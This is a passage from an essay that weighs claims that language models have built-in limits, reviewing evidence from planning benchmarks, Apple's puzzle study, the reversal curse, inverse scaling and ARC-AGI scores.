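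A checker outside the model has an even larger effect. Suppose the 10,000 tokens form 100 steps of 100 tokens each. With p = 0.999, each step is right about 90% of the time. If a program reliably recognises wrong steps and the model repeats them until they are right, the whole text will be right, and the model will have written only about 11% more. The Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which Williams described as 17 million lines long, would be very hard to explain without such a checker. Even with just one token per line and one error per million tokens, the formula gives a text of that length about a one in 24 million chance of containing no errors. Lean rejects faulty steps, so whoever or whatever is writing the proof can replace them.

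Models have also become better at writing long texts without a checker. *Beyond Exponential Decay* notes that current models stay coherent over many pages and routinely correct themselves, which does not fit a fixed risk of error per token with no chance of recovery. Errors still accumulate in some long tasks, and LeCun was right to see length as a problem. But the formula does not show that writing one token after another makes the problem impossible to fix.

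### What LeCun argues now

LeCun still thinks that language models are the wrong route to human-level intelligence, but he has other reasons. In March 2024, on the Lex Fridman Podcast (*Transcript for Yann Lecun*), he called their reasoning very primitive because they spend the same amount of computation on every token, however hard the question. He agreed that this was a fundamental flaw and expected systems that plan their answers to have an extremely different design. He was right about the computation per token, but he also mentioned a way around the limit: total computation grows with the number of tokens. Six months later, OpenAI released o1-preview, which it had trained to write a longer chain of thought for harder problems.

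In November 2025, LeCun announced plans to leave Meta and pursue other kinds of AI at a new company, The Decoder reported. Early in 2026, LeCun and Manyika discussed three limitations of language models in *Learning Abstractions*, and compounding error was not among them. First, the physical world is too noisy to predict in every detail, so a system has to learn abstract descriptions and predict with those. Second, a "pure" language model has no model of the world with which to search for a good plan. Third, developers can never train it on every question people might ask, so it will sometimes fail at something very basic.

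He accepts that a system performs a search when it generates many candidate answers and selects the best, but he no longer considers such a system a pure language model. He also has no doubt that machines will one day match people in every domain. His present claim therefore covers only a narrow class of systems, which makes it easier to defend than "doomed". It also applies to fewer of the products people use, since he would place many of them outside that class.

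### When an argument from mechanism is valid

An argument about how neural networks work can start from a true premise and a true theorem and still fail to show that a task is impossible, because neither may apply to the task. In BLOG@CACM's *When Colorless Green DNNs Sleep Furiously in an Unexplainable Fantasy*, the AI researcher Walid Saba argues that nobody can ever automate programming, because a machine testing its own program would have to solve the halting problem. The theorem rules out a single method that can tell whether any given program will stop. Human programmers have no such method either, but they still write software. A programmer needs to know only whether a particular program works, and can write it so that it obviously stops, or cut off a test that runs too long.

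In his 2001 book *The Algebraic Mind*, Marcus gave an example of an argument that does work. A network has to copy binary numbers, with a separate input unit and output unit for each digit. It trains only on even numbers, which all end in 0. When Marcus tested such a network on 1111, it tended to answer 1110.

The failure comes from the learning rule, which changes a connection in proportion to the activity of the unit that feeds it. The input unit for the last digit is always 0 during training, so its connections never change. The output unit for the last digit learns only to produce 0. Training on the other digits does not help, because each has its own output unit with separate weights. Each step from the mechanism to the failure can be checked, and more even numbers or more training will not change the outcome.

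By the same reasoning, a few odd numbers in the training data would remove the limit, as would a single input unit that holds the whole number. The reasoning also shows why the conclusion does not carry over to transformers. A transformer applies the same weights at every position in a text, so what it learns about copying one digit can help it copy the next.

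## When the test causes the failure

Marcus could explain why his copying network turned 1111 into 1110, but most reports of AI failures don't include such an explanation. When a system does badly on a test, people conclude that it lacks the ability being tested, which assumes that nothing else caused the failure.

Psychologists who study babies have learned to check this assumption. Babies drop their toys, seemingly without concern, which might suggest that they don't know objects fall. But babies also have poor control of their hands. When researchers showed them puppet shows instead, the babies looked longer at objects floating in mid-air than at objects resting on a surface, as if the floating surprised them. Firestone (2020) argues in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* that people who test machines should take the same care.

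Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, point out that a system's performance on a test can overstate or understate its competence, meaning what it can actually do. A student who cheats may do well without knowing the material, and a student who knows it may panic and do badly. Researchers readily suspect language models of succeeding without competence, but seldom consider that a model may fail despite having it. Millière and Rathkopf regard this as a sign of anthropocentric bias, which means judging machines by human standards without a good reason. Another form of the bias is dismissing a success only because the machine didn't reach the answer the way a human would.

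### Fair comparisons between people and machines

Giving the machine human limits can make a comparison fairer. Changes too small for people to see can make an image-recognition network classify a photograph of a cat as a dog. Some researchers concluded that networks process images very differently from people. But a network receives the exact value of every pixel, while people look at a screen through imperfect eyes. Firestone describes an experiment in which researchers put a model of the human retina in front of several networks and looked for changes that still fooled them. With those changes, the cat looked like a dog to people too, at least at a brief glance.

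It can also help to test people under the same limits as the machine. Some networks confidently label a meaningless pattern of bars "crossword puzzle", but they have to choose from a fixed list of labels that doesn't include "some bars". When people had to choose from the same list, they agreed with the network more often than chance would predict.

A fair comparison of people and neural networks sometimes needs different test materials for each. People can recognise an aeroplane from a small patch of a photograph, but their accuracy drops suddenly if the patch shrinks a little further. Networks showed the same sudden drop on patches chosen for them. On patches taken from experiments on people, their accuracy had seemed to decline gradually, which looked like a fundamental difference.

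Firestone also looked for a failure that fair testing would not remove, and found one in judging whether two shapes are the same. Researchers had trained nine convolutional networks (which apply the same small filters all over an image) to do this, and none did much better than guessing. On one problem that people learn from six examples, the best network was still near chance after a million. Eyesight, the choice of labels and the selection of images could not explain this. Firestone concluded that the difference between people and these networks was probably deep, though he allowed that another test might show otherwise.

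The networks needed different training. Tartaglini, Feucht and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Neural Networks Can Learn Generalizable Same-Different Visual Relations*, found that some transformers, which have a different architecture, could make the judgement almost perfectly on new kinds of images. Gupta, Rane and colleagues (2025), in *Convolutional Neural Networks Can (Meta-)Learn the Same-Different Relation*, returned to the original convolutional designs and kept the same training data, changing only the learning method. The new method looks for starting weights from which a network can learn many related tasks after a little practice. With ordinary training, the networks mostly stayed at chance. With the new method, a six-layer network was almost perfect, and it reached about 95% on most kinds of shapes it had not seen in training. Firestone's reasoning was careful, but showing that a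 test is fair rules out only the test as the cause of a failure.

### What can hide an ability in a language model

In 2022 Yair Lakretz and colleagues compared people with language models on sentences in which a verb must agree with a distant noun, such as "The dogs that the man with the hats feeds are hungry". People did better on the hardest sentences, but they had received instructions, practice and feedback, while the models had no preparation. Millière and Rathkopf describe how Andrew Lampinen repeated the test with a few worked examples in the prompt. The models then did as well as people or better, even on sentences with deeper nesting than the people had faced.

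Millière and Rathkopf call this an auxiliary task demand, which is something a test requires besides the ability it is meant to measure. Here, the models had to work out what the experimenters wanted without the help that the people were given. Jennifer Hu and Michael Frank found another example when they asked models whether "Every child has studied" or "Every child have studied" was the better sentence. Models often did better when the researchers instead checked which sentence the model gave a higher probability. Answering the question requires the ability to answer questions about grammar as well as a sense of grammar.

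A model may also have too little computation available during the test. Huginn, an experimental model, can repeat its internal calculation as often as the user likes before it answers. Its developers gave it a sentence about someone making lamps from glow sticks in jars who "had to get larger jars because the ____ were too big". With the same weights and the same sentence, Huginn's answer was "jars" after a few repetitions and the correct "glow sticks" after more.

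Interference inside the model can also cause wrong answers. Small transformers learning to add numbers and keep the remainder after division may already contain a general method for doing so, but answers they memorised earlier interfere with it until further training removes them.

The danger of blaming the test is that, with enough ingenuity, one can excuse any failure. Martha Lewis and Melanie Mitchell gave models letter puzzles such as "ABC becomes ABE, so what does MNO become?", but with a shuffled alphabet. Scores fell, and they concluded that the models had no general ability to reason by analogy. Taylor Webb and colleagues replied that the shuffled version requires counting positions in the alphabet, which the models did badly without tools. Both sides could be right about the scores and still disagree about whether counting is part of reasoning by analogy. Such an excuse is only a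 hypothesis until someone tests it, either by running an experiment that removes the suspected obstacle or by looking inside the model to see which mechanism failed.

The human side of the comparison needs checking too. Buckner (2019), in *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence*, uses the word "anthropofabulation" for much the same mistake as Papert's "superhuman human" fallacy. *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) gives an example from linguistics, where researchers may dismiss people's grammatical slips as performance errors but expect near-perfect scores from a model before crediting it with knowing grammar.

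### Why language models miscount letters

In 2024 a popular way to make a chatbot fail was to ask how many times the letter r occurs in "strawberry". Chatbots often answered two instead of three. A language model never receives the letters, so this mistake doesn't prove that it can't count to three. The software that prepares its input might split the word into the tokens "str", "aw" and "berry" and pass on a number for each, such as 496, 675 and 15717.

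The model can't work out from the number 15717 that "berry" contains two r's. It has to have learned the spelling from other text. People face the same problem when they see "17" and have to say how many times the letter e occurs in the word. They have to remember how to spell "seventeen" before they can count the four e's.

A better test of counting would present the word as s-t-r-a-w-b-e-r-r-y, so that each letter is usually a separate token. If the model then answers three, the encoding caused the mistake. If it still answers two, it has trouble counting. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) includes tokenisation among the things that can make performance a poor guide to competence. A model can often get round the tokenisation problem without help by spelling the word out in its chain of thought before counting.

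### The Illusion of Thinking

In June 2025, *The Illusion of Thinking*, a paper from Apple (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025), started a much larger argument about whether a test had caused the failures it found. The paper examined reasoning models, which are language models trained to write a long chain of thought before they answer. The researchers distrusted the usual mathematics tests because the answers might have leaked into the training data, so they used four puzzles, each of which they could make harder in small steps.

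| Puzzle | Task | Fewest moves | Where DeepSeek-R1 collapsed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tower of Hanoi | Move n disks to another peg one at a time, never placing a larger disk on a smaller one | 2^n − 1 | 9 disks (511 moves) |
| Checker Jumping | Swap n red and n blue checkers in a row with one free space, without moving backwards | (n + 1)^2 − 1 | 4 of each colour (24 moves) |
| River Crossing | Take n actors and their n agents across in a small boat. No actor may be with another agent unless their own agent is there | 11 for three pairs | 3 pairs |
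| Blocks World | Rearrange n blocks in stacks, moving only the top ones | Roughly proportional to n | 30 blocks |

Shojaee and colleagues compared Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet with and without its thinking mode, and DeepSeek-R1 with DeepSeek-V3, a similar model that doesn't reason at length. They also tested OpenAI's o3-mini and a smaller version of R1. The Claude and DeepSeek models could write up to 64,000 tokens. Each model had 25 attempts at each puzzle size. A program checked every move, and one illegal move made the whole answer wrong.

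On easy puzzles, the ordinary models did at least as well as the reasoning models and wrote less. The reasoning models did better on puzzles of medium difficulty, but on hard ones the accuracy of both kinds fell to zero. The reasoning models wrote more as the puzzles became harder, but near the size at which they started to fail, they began to write less, even though they had plenty of tokens left. This was most obvious in o3-mini. Putting a solution method in the prompt made almost no difference. Shojaee and colleagues thought the drop in effort suggested "an inherent compute scaling limit".

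### Objections from a joke

The best-known reply was Lawsen's Comment, most of which Claude Opus wrote. The Decoder reported that Lawsen later called it a joke full of errors. Kellogg (2025), in *Bluesky Thread*, quotes him as saying he had intended "obvious satire" and realised his mistake when a researcher told him that real conference submissions were often about as good. Marcus, in *Five quick updates about that Apple reasoning paper*, dismissed the Comment because it was a joke. But a joke can contain a correct argument, so the Comment's objections have to be checked one by one.

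The objection about River Crossing is correct. Apple's puzzles with four or more pairs used a three-seat boat, which can get at most five pairs across. The original paper still included puzzles with six or more pairs, and a model that recognised that these had no solution would have scored zero on them.

The objection about output length is right only for the largest Tower of Hanoi puzzles. Lawsen estimates that each move takes about 10 tokens. Twelve disks need 4,095 moves, or about 41,000 tokens, which is within the 64,000-token limit. Thirteen disks need about 82,000 tokens, so failures with thirteen or more disks are not evidence about reasoning. But nine disks need only about 5,100 tokens, and most models had already collapsed by that size. Lawsen admits this in a revised version and suggests that the models chose to stop early. One model had written that it would stop "to avoid making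 this too long".

Lawsen also asked several models for a short program that would print the solution for 15 disks, and they nearly always succeeded, though he ran few trials. The program uses a simple method, which is to move all but the largest disk to the spare peg, move the largest disk, then move the others on top of it. The models evidently knew this method, but they could have memorised the program, since the puzzle is a standard programming exercise. Writing the program is also different from carrying out hundreds of moves without a mistake.

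A smaller objection from Lawsen is that the Blocks World prompt asked for the shortest solution, which is much harder than finding just any solution, even though the checking program also accepted longer ones. The prompt in Apple's later version does not ask for the shortest solution.

### Apple's replies

In that later version, Shojaee and colleagues removed the Tower of Hanoi puzzles with more than 12 disks and the River Crossing puzzles with six or more pairs. They explain that River Crossing becomes a different kind of puzzle at six pairs because a four-seat boat becomes the best choice, but never say that their own puzzles had no solution. They argue that the finding still stands because most models already failed with three pairs, which takes only 11 moves.

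They also found that with eight disks, the first wrong move typically came after about 40 or 50 of the 255 moves, so the models were making mistakes and not just cutting a correct list short. To test whether unlucky token choices were to blame, as the compounding-error argument might suggest, they had R1 always pick the most probable token. It still collapsed, at eight disks instead of nine.

Critics had suggested that the method in the prompt didn't help with the Tower of Hanoi because the models already knew it. Shojaee and colleagues therefore repeated the experiment with Checker Jumping, which is less familiar, and again supplying a method made no real difference. They concluded that the models have trouble carrying out steps even when told what the steps are. That is a fair reading for the Tower of Hanoi, where the method determines every move. But the method they supplied for Checker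 Jumping tries each possible move and goes back when it gets stuck. Working through it by hand could take far more than 24 steps, so it is not surprising that it didn't help.

Shojaee and colleagues' own explanation for the River Crossing results also weakens the case for an inherent limit. Claude solved the Tower of Hanoi with five disks, which takes 31 moves, almost every time, but it failed at River Crossing with three pairs. They suspect that the web contains few examples of the larger River Crossing puzzles. If so, the training data caused the failure, and training on other data might prevent it.

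Nobody has established why the models wrote less on the hardest puzzles. The Decoder quotes Lawrence Chan of METR, who thought the models were sensibly avoiding writing out thousands of moves that they would probably get wrong. In his post *beware general claims about generalizable reasoning*, Chan advised readers not to change their minds much about the fundamental limits of language models because of this one paper. Whatever the reason, models learn how long to think during training, so a tendency to stop early could be fixable.

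### What survived the re-run

A month after Apple's paper, Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, tried two of the puzzles on Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, with ten trials per setting. For the Tower of Hanoi, they asked for only a few moves at a time and started each new request from the position the model had reached. This should have solved the problem if long answers were the cause, but the model still failed consistently with about eight or more disks. Two copies of the model working together did even worse, often making legal moves back and forth without getting closer to a solution.

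The River Crossing results were very different once every puzzle had a solution. Gemini had little trouble with two-seat boats, which can take up to three pairs across, although most of the models Apple tested had failed with three pairs. It also solved puzzles with 100 pairs and a four-seat boat. The solution is long but easy, because sending two pairs across and one pair back, over and over, gets everyone over in 197 crossings. The model often failed with four or five pairs and a three-seat boat, where no such routine works.

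This re-run shows that not every reasoning model failed at three pairs, even in 2025. Gemini was not among the models Apple tested, so the re-run can't show whether those models would have done better on a fairer test.

*BeyondBench* (Srivastava, Hussain and colleagues, 2025) is a larger test that avoids both main flaws. Its software generates new problems, checks that each has a solution, and leaves out any whose answer would be too long for the model. Across 101 models, accuracy still fell sharply as problems became harder. Gemini 2.5 Pro averaged 56% on the hardest group, which includes the Tower of Hanoi and Sudoku. Impossible puzzles and output limits are therefore unlikely to explain the whole pattern, although *BeyondBench* did not repeat Apple's experiment.

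So part of Apple's finding holds. Several reasoning models of 2025 could not reliably write out a few hundred moves of the Tower of Hanoi without the help of a program, and they failed well before they ran out of space. The results for six or more pairs and for more than 12 disks should be ignored. The claim of an inherent limit was never well supported, because all the evidence came from a handful of models released within months of each other. That evidence gives no reason to think that the models of December 2026 would fail at the same sizes.

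### When a test makes a model look too good

Shojaee and colleagues at Apple were reasonably worried about leaked answers. They point out that people did better on the 2025 edition of AIME, an American mathematics competition, than on the 2024 edition, while models did worse. The newer exam was probably not harder, so the models may have seen some of the older questions during training.

A model can also score well by using a shortcut. Firestone describes networks that recognised animals in ordinary photographs but labelled a cat as an elephant when it was shown with an elephant's skin texture. They had been relying on texture, which works when each animal has its usual skin or fur. Networks learned to use shape instead when researchers trained them on images in which texture was no longer a useful clue.

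To detect either problem, testers can change something that shouldn't matter, such as the wording of a question or the names in a planning puzzle. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans* (Reddy and Karmakar, 2026) reports such a test on 100 questions from MMLU, a widely used multiple-choice test of academic and professional knowledge. When key names were replaced with indirect descriptions, the average accuracy of six models fell from 61.5% to 54.5%. In law and ethics it fell by almost 20 percentage points, though each subject had only about 17 questions. The models could have memorised the original questions, but bad rewording could also explain the drop. OpenAI's GPT-4o, which wrote the new versions, was the only model that did no worse on them.

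The test may have caused another failure in the same study. DeepSeek-R1 got 29% of the original questions right, barely more than the 25% expected from guessing among four options. It also scored exactly zero on two tests of word-for-word recall, on which every other model scored at least 13%. Reddy and Karmakar attribute this to an unusual form of memorisation. A simpler possibility is that their software misread the model's answers because they came after a long chain of thought.

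## Failures that disappear in later models

A fair test can show that today's models fail at a task, but not why they fail. Each model combines an architecture, a size, training data and a training method, and any of these could cause a low score. Someone who concludes from the score that "transformers cannot do this" is blaming the architecture without ruling out the other causes.

Researchers have to change one thing at a time to separate the causes. They can train the same architecture at several sizes on the same data. If the score rises with size, the smaller models failed because they were too small. If it doesn't, researchers can keep the size fixed and change the data or the training method. The architecture becomes the most likely cause only if none of these changes helps. Outsiders can rarely run such experiments on the best models, because companies tend to change several things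 at once and publish few details.

A score that stays flat as models get larger is better evidence of a built-in limit than a single low score, because it makes model size an unlikely cause of the failure. It still isn't proof, because the cause could be anything the researchers held fixed. All-or-nothing marking can also hide progress. Suppose a task takes ten steps and one mistake ruins the answer. A model that gets each step right with probability 0.3 solves about six tasks in a million (0.3^10). Doubling the probability to 0.6 raises the success rate only to 0.6%, so both models seem stuck near zero although the second is twice as good at each step. At 0.9 the model solves 35% of the tasks, and at 0.99 it solves 90%.

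### Planning with coloured blocks

Blocksworld, one of the four puzzles in Apple's study, has long been a standard toy problem in automated planning. A hand can pick up a coloured block from the table or from another block, and put it down on either, but it can only pick up a block with nothing on top of it.

*PlanBench* (Valmeekam, Olmo and colleagues, 2022) gives an example with two stacks of blocks, yellow on orange and red on blue. The goal is to have orange on red. The shortest plan has four steps: unstack yellow, put it down, pick up orange, and stack it on red. GPT-4 found a valid plan with six steps, because it also unnecessarily took red off blue.

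PlanBench is a set of planning tests from the group of Subbarao Kambhampati, a planning researcher at Arizona State University. It includes disguised versions of the same tasks. In one, the plan above changes from "unstack, put down, pick up, stack" to "feast, succumb, attack, overcome". Another version uses random strings. The prompt still explains what each action does and when it is allowed. A classical planner, a program that searches systematically through possible actions, does equally well on every version because it doesn't use the meanings of the words.

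Language models did far worse on the disguised tasks. *On the Planning Abilities of Large Language Models* (Valmeekam, Sreedharan and colleagues, 2023) tested GPT-4, and *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?* (Valmeekam, Stechly and Kambhampati, 2024) added newer models. The table shows how many of 600 tasks each model solved without a worked example in the prompt.

| Model | Plain words | Misleading words | Random strings |
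|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 210 | 1 | 0 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 356 | 0 | not reported |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 376 | 5 | not reported |
| o1-preview | 587 | 317 | 224 |

Before o1-preview, this looked like strong evidence of a built-in limit. The disguised tasks are no harder than the plain ones, so a system that reasons from the stated rules should solve about as many of them. *LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks* (Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues, 2024) concluded that language models retrieve plans resembling those in their training text and cannot plan by themselves.

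Other experiments supported the same conclusion. Giving GPT-4 a dictionary for translating the disguised words back into plain ones raised its score only to 10%. Its plans for the disguised tasks were also far from correct. The 2023 study gave them as drafts to LPG, a planner that repairs faulty plans, and LPG needed about 16 search steps on average, the same as when it started without a draft. GPT-4's drafts for the plain tasks cut this to about 9. *Chasing Progress, Not Perfection* (2024) describes a language model trained specifically to plan that solved none of the disguised tasks. The model tended to ignore the new rules and answer with actions from ordinary Blocksworld.

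In September 2024, OpenAI released its reasoning model o1-preview. Kambhampati's group tested it within about a week and reported the jump shown in the table. They also found that it solved only 26 of 110 larger tasks, with 6 to 20 blocks, and cost $42 per 100 tasks, compared with $1.80 for GPT-4. They did not withdraw their verdict on ordinary language models, because they regarded o1 as a fundamentally different kind of model.

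### From zero to the level of the best planners

*Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp, 2025) reports a much harder test, with 360 newly generated tasks, 45 in each of eight domains from the 2023 International Planning Competition. The domains include Blocksworld, Sokoban (a box-pushing puzzle) and package delivery by lorry. PlanBench's standard Blocksworld tasks have at most 5 blocks and need at most 16 steps, while the new ones have up to 477 blocks and can take more than 1,000 steps. Each model had one attempt per task and no tools, and a program checked every plan. In the disguised version, random strings replaced all the names.

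| System | Plain tasks solved (of 360) | Disguised tasks solved (of 360) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |
| Scorpion Maidu, the best classical planner tested | 234 | 234 |

The GPT-4.1 in this test dates from April 2025 and the GPT-5 from August 2025. In April, someone could have cited two generations of OpenAI models that solved none of the disguised tasks. Less than four months later, GPT-5 solved 152. Corrêa and colleagues think its training for reasoning problems is the likely reason, but OpenAI may have changed other things too, so the comparison can't isolate the cause. Comparing DeepSeek-R1 with DeepSeek-V3, as Apple's researchers did with their puzzles, would be a better test.

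Gemini's reasoning text shows that it often recognised four of the disguised domains (Blocksworld, Sokoban, Transport and Floortile, a puzzle about robots painting tiles) from their structure alone. Memories of similar puzzles may have helped it there, but recognition can't explain why disguising the domains lowered its score so little. The number of tasks it solved fell by seven in both groups, from 104 to 97 on those four domains and from 141 to 134 on the four it never recognised.

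The classical planners keep some large advantages. They run on a single processor core and usually finish within seconds, while DeepSeek-R1 needs more than 1,000 gigabytes of graphics memory. Gemini's lead also depends on the planners being limited to 30 minutes and 8 gigabytes of memory per task, and even then Scorpion Maidu beat it in four of the eight domains. A language model can't guarantee that its plan is valid or that it will find a plan whenever one exists. The test accepted any valid plan, but finding the shortest one, called optimal planning, is much harder. Corrêa and colleagues say classical planners still have a decisive advantage at optimal planning, though they did not test the language models on it.

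These are reasons to use a classical planner when someone has already written the problem in formal notation, but none of them is a reason to say that language models cannot plan.

### The reversal curse

A person who learns that Valentina Tereshkova was the first woman in space can also say who the first woman in space was. In *The Reversal Curse*, Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) found that language models often can't do this with facts they learn in training. They trained GPT-3 further on invented facts, such as "The composer of 'Abyssal Melodies' is Uriah Hawthorne". The model was right 96.7% of the time when given the description and asked for the name, which was the order used in training, but 0.1% of the time when given the name and asked for the description.

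Berglund and colleagues had much better evidence than a single low score. The failure was the same in GPT-3 models with 350 million to 175 billion weights, and it also appeared in Meta's Llama models. Because exact scoring might hide progress, they also checked whether a description made the right name even slightly more probable than a random one, for facts the model had learned with the name first. They found no detectable difference at any size.

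GPT-4 showed a similar pattern with real people. It could name a celebrity's parent 79% of the time, but when given the parent, it could name the celebrity only 33% of the time. Models could easily reverse a fact that was in the prompt, so the problem was in how training stores facts rather than a general inability to infer "B is A" from "A is B".

Berglund and colleagues acknowledged that they could not easily rule out an untried setting that would avoid the failure. They had varied the model size, model family and training examples, but every model learned by predicting the next token. Learning to predict B after A does not require a model to predict A from B.

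Two months later, *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023) reported that GLM, a model that learns by filling in missing stretches of text, scored about 80% on a reversal task where Llama scored zero. Training Llama with a different objective then raised its score by about 70 percentage points. Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, had success with the simpler method of training on every text both forwards and backwards while keeping names intact.

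Even so, Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge* that many researchers continued to treat the failure as "an inherent, fundamental limit" of models that predict the next token. The team kept next-token prediction and changed only the data. Alongside "The name of Alice's husband is Bob", they added sentences such as "The wife of Alice's husband is Alice", which never say who Bob's wife is. A small Llama model went from getting almost no reversals right to getting about half right. But the remedy is fragile. It worked only 10% of the time with names three tokens long, and the simpler sentence "The name of Alice is Alice" didn't help at all.

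These remedies may not teach a model to infer the reverse of a fact. In *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026) found that accuracy on reversed facts was still near zero with ordinary training. Training the model to fill in hidden parts of each fact raised accuracy, but only if the model sometimes had to predict the entity that the reverse question would ask for. The model appeared to store a fact and its reverse as separate entries.

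Large models still have some of this trouble with real facts. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 could supply 95–98% of the facts when shown the original passage leading up to them, but without thinking first they could not reliably answer questions about 25–33% of them. The models did worse on reverse questions than on direct ones, but not when they only had to recognise the answer in a multiple-choice test. So part of the difficulty is retrieving facts they have stored. Thinking before answering helps, especially with reverse questions. *Thinking to Recall* (2026) suggests that writing down related facts first helps a model recall the answer.

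The limit therefore applies only to models trained on a fact in only one order, using ordinary next-token prediction. It isn't inherent to the transformer architecture, and it doesn't apply to facts in the prompt.

### When bigger models did worse

Performance that falls as models get larger should suggest a built-in limit even more strongly than performance that stays flat. The Inverse Scaling Prize, a contest that began in 2022, gave prizes to eleven tasks on which larger language models do worse than smaller ones. In one of them, Hindsight Neglect, the model must judge whether a bet was worth taking given its odds. The worked examples in the prompt all describe good bets that won and bad bets that lost, so a model can wrongly learn to judge by the outcome. The larger models in the contest were more likely to do this.

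*Inverse scaling can become U-shaped* (2022) extended the tests to Google's PaLM models, with up to 540 billion weights. As the models grew, performance fell and then rose again on six of the eleven tasks, kept falling on four, and improved throughout on one. When the prompt included a single worked example, all the tasks that had shown inverse scaling became U-shaped or flat.

*Inverse Scaling* (2023), the report on the prize, notes OpenAI's finding that performance on Hindsight Neglect recovered with GPT-4, but questions whether GPT-4 belongs to the same series as the earlier models. If it doesn't, something other than size may have caused the recovery. Trends can also reverse in the other direction. Larger models first did better and then worse on a prompt injection task, so improvement with size doesn't guarantee that a weakness will disappear.

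### Signs that were visible at the time

Some of the evidence against the judgement that models could not plan was already in the papers that supported it, so there was reason to doubt it even before later models could plan.

Kambhampati and colleagues wrote in 2024 that the choice of language model made little difference to the results. In their own table, however, Gemini Pro solved 3 of the 600 plain tasks and Claude 3 Opus solved 356. Scores had also risen quickly within OpenAI's series, where GPT-3 solved 6 plain tasks and GPT-4 solved 206 when the prompt included one worked example. Only scores on the disguised tasks stayed near zero, where all-or-nothing marking hides the most partial progress.

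The 2023 study also tried a prompt that had GPT-4 write down the position of the blocks after every action. On the disguised tasks, this raised its score from 26 to 54 out of 600. The weights were the same, and chance is an unlikely explanation for a doubling across 600 tasks. Valmeekam and colleagues did not consider the improvement significant, and 9% is a bad score, but the doubling was a reason to ask what would happen if someone trained a model to work like this.

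Nobody had yet tested that, because the studies had compared models of different sizes and from different companies but had hardly varied the training method. The models had learned to predict text and then to give answers that people liked. When Kambhampati and colleagues trained GPT-3 further, their 1,000 examples contained finished plans without the reasoning behind them. They also argued that a system which takes constant time per token cannot be reasoning in a principled way. They conceded in a footnote that chain of thought changes the question, and theorists had by then proved that writing out intermediate steps removes the fixed limit on computation.

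Of 50 people who tried a plain Blocksworld task, 39 solved it. The study reports no human results for the disguised version, so no data supported the assumption that changing the words would not affect people's performance.

The evidence of early 2024 did support a narrower claim, that the language models then available could not plan reliably and that nobody should carry out their plans unchecked. Kambhampati's group had a good remedy. They let the model propose a plan and had a separate program point out the plan's mistakes. With up to 15 rounds of feedback, GPT-4 solved 41 of 50 plain tasks that it had previously failed.

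Claims about current models can also rest on scores from older ones. *When Planning Problems Become Hard for LLMs* (Debnath, Adedigba and Mallipeddi, October 2026) says that frontier models solve fewer than 3% of standard planning problems, citing a 2023 paper. Its own experiment is a good test of how much names matter to one model, Qwen 2.5-72B, released in 2024. The model solved 27 of 40 Blocksworld tasks with the usual names, and 16 of the same tasks when they were disguised by replacing every name. But the experiment limited the model's output to 2,048 tokens, while Gemini 3.1 Pro sometimes used as many as 65,536 tokens of reasoning on a disguised task.

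## Whether a repaired system is still the same kind of system

After o1-preview solved planning tasks that earlier language models had failed, Kambhampati's group still held that language models cannot plan, because it regarded o1 as a different kind of system. Someone who considers o1 a language model would say its success refuted the claim. That success is consistent with the claim if the claim covers only models that answer without reasoning at length, but contradicts it if the claim covers every system built on a language model. If nobody says beforehand which systems a claim covers, both sides can say they were right.

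This has happened repeatedly with ARC-AGI, a series of puzzle tests by the French AI researcher François Chollet.

### Chollet's puzzles and his claim

Each puzzle in ARC-AGI-1, which Chollet published in 2019, shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The same unstated rule turns the first grid of each pair into the second, for example by filling every closed shape with red. The solver must work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. Rules differ from puzzle to puzzle, so memorising old solutions helps little. People find the puzzles easy. According to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), a report on the yearly contest that uses the tests, two people who tried the private puzzles scored 97% and 98%.

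In ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024), Chollet argued that language models could not solve new puzzles by themselves, however large they became. In his view, a language model stores millions of small programs picked up from human text, and a prompt makes it fetch one and run it. This can make it very good at familiar tasks, but a new puzzle requires combining known programs into a new one, and he thought the models had no way to do that. The ARC-AGI scores fitted his account. GPT-3 scored 0% in 2020 and GPT-4o only 5% in 2024, while programs that simply tried many possible rules had reached up to 50% years earlier.

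In December 2024 a preview of OpenAI's reasoning model o3 scored 75.7%. ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the tests, has since released two harder versions. Most of the scores below come from its pages, including *Results*. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) gives the 70.3% in the last row.

| Date | Model | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3, standard set-up | ARC-AGI-3, adapted set-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
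| 2024 | GPT-4o | 5% | – | – | – |
| December 2024 | o3 (preview) | 75.7% | – | – | – |
| Spring 2025 | o3 (as released) | 53% | 3% | – | – |
| December 2025 | Claude Opus 4.5 | – | 37.6% | – | – |
| March 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | – | – | 0.5% | – |
| July 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | 97.5% | 92.5% | 7.8% | – |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 98.5% | 95.0% | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| November 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra | 98.5% | 95.8% | 70.3% | 100% |

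ARC-AGI-2 keeps the coloured grids but uses more complicated rules. The average person scores 60% on it, according to *OpenAI's o3 model scores 3% on the ARC-AGI-2 benchmark*. Models went from 3% to well above that in just over a year.

### How Chollet classified o3

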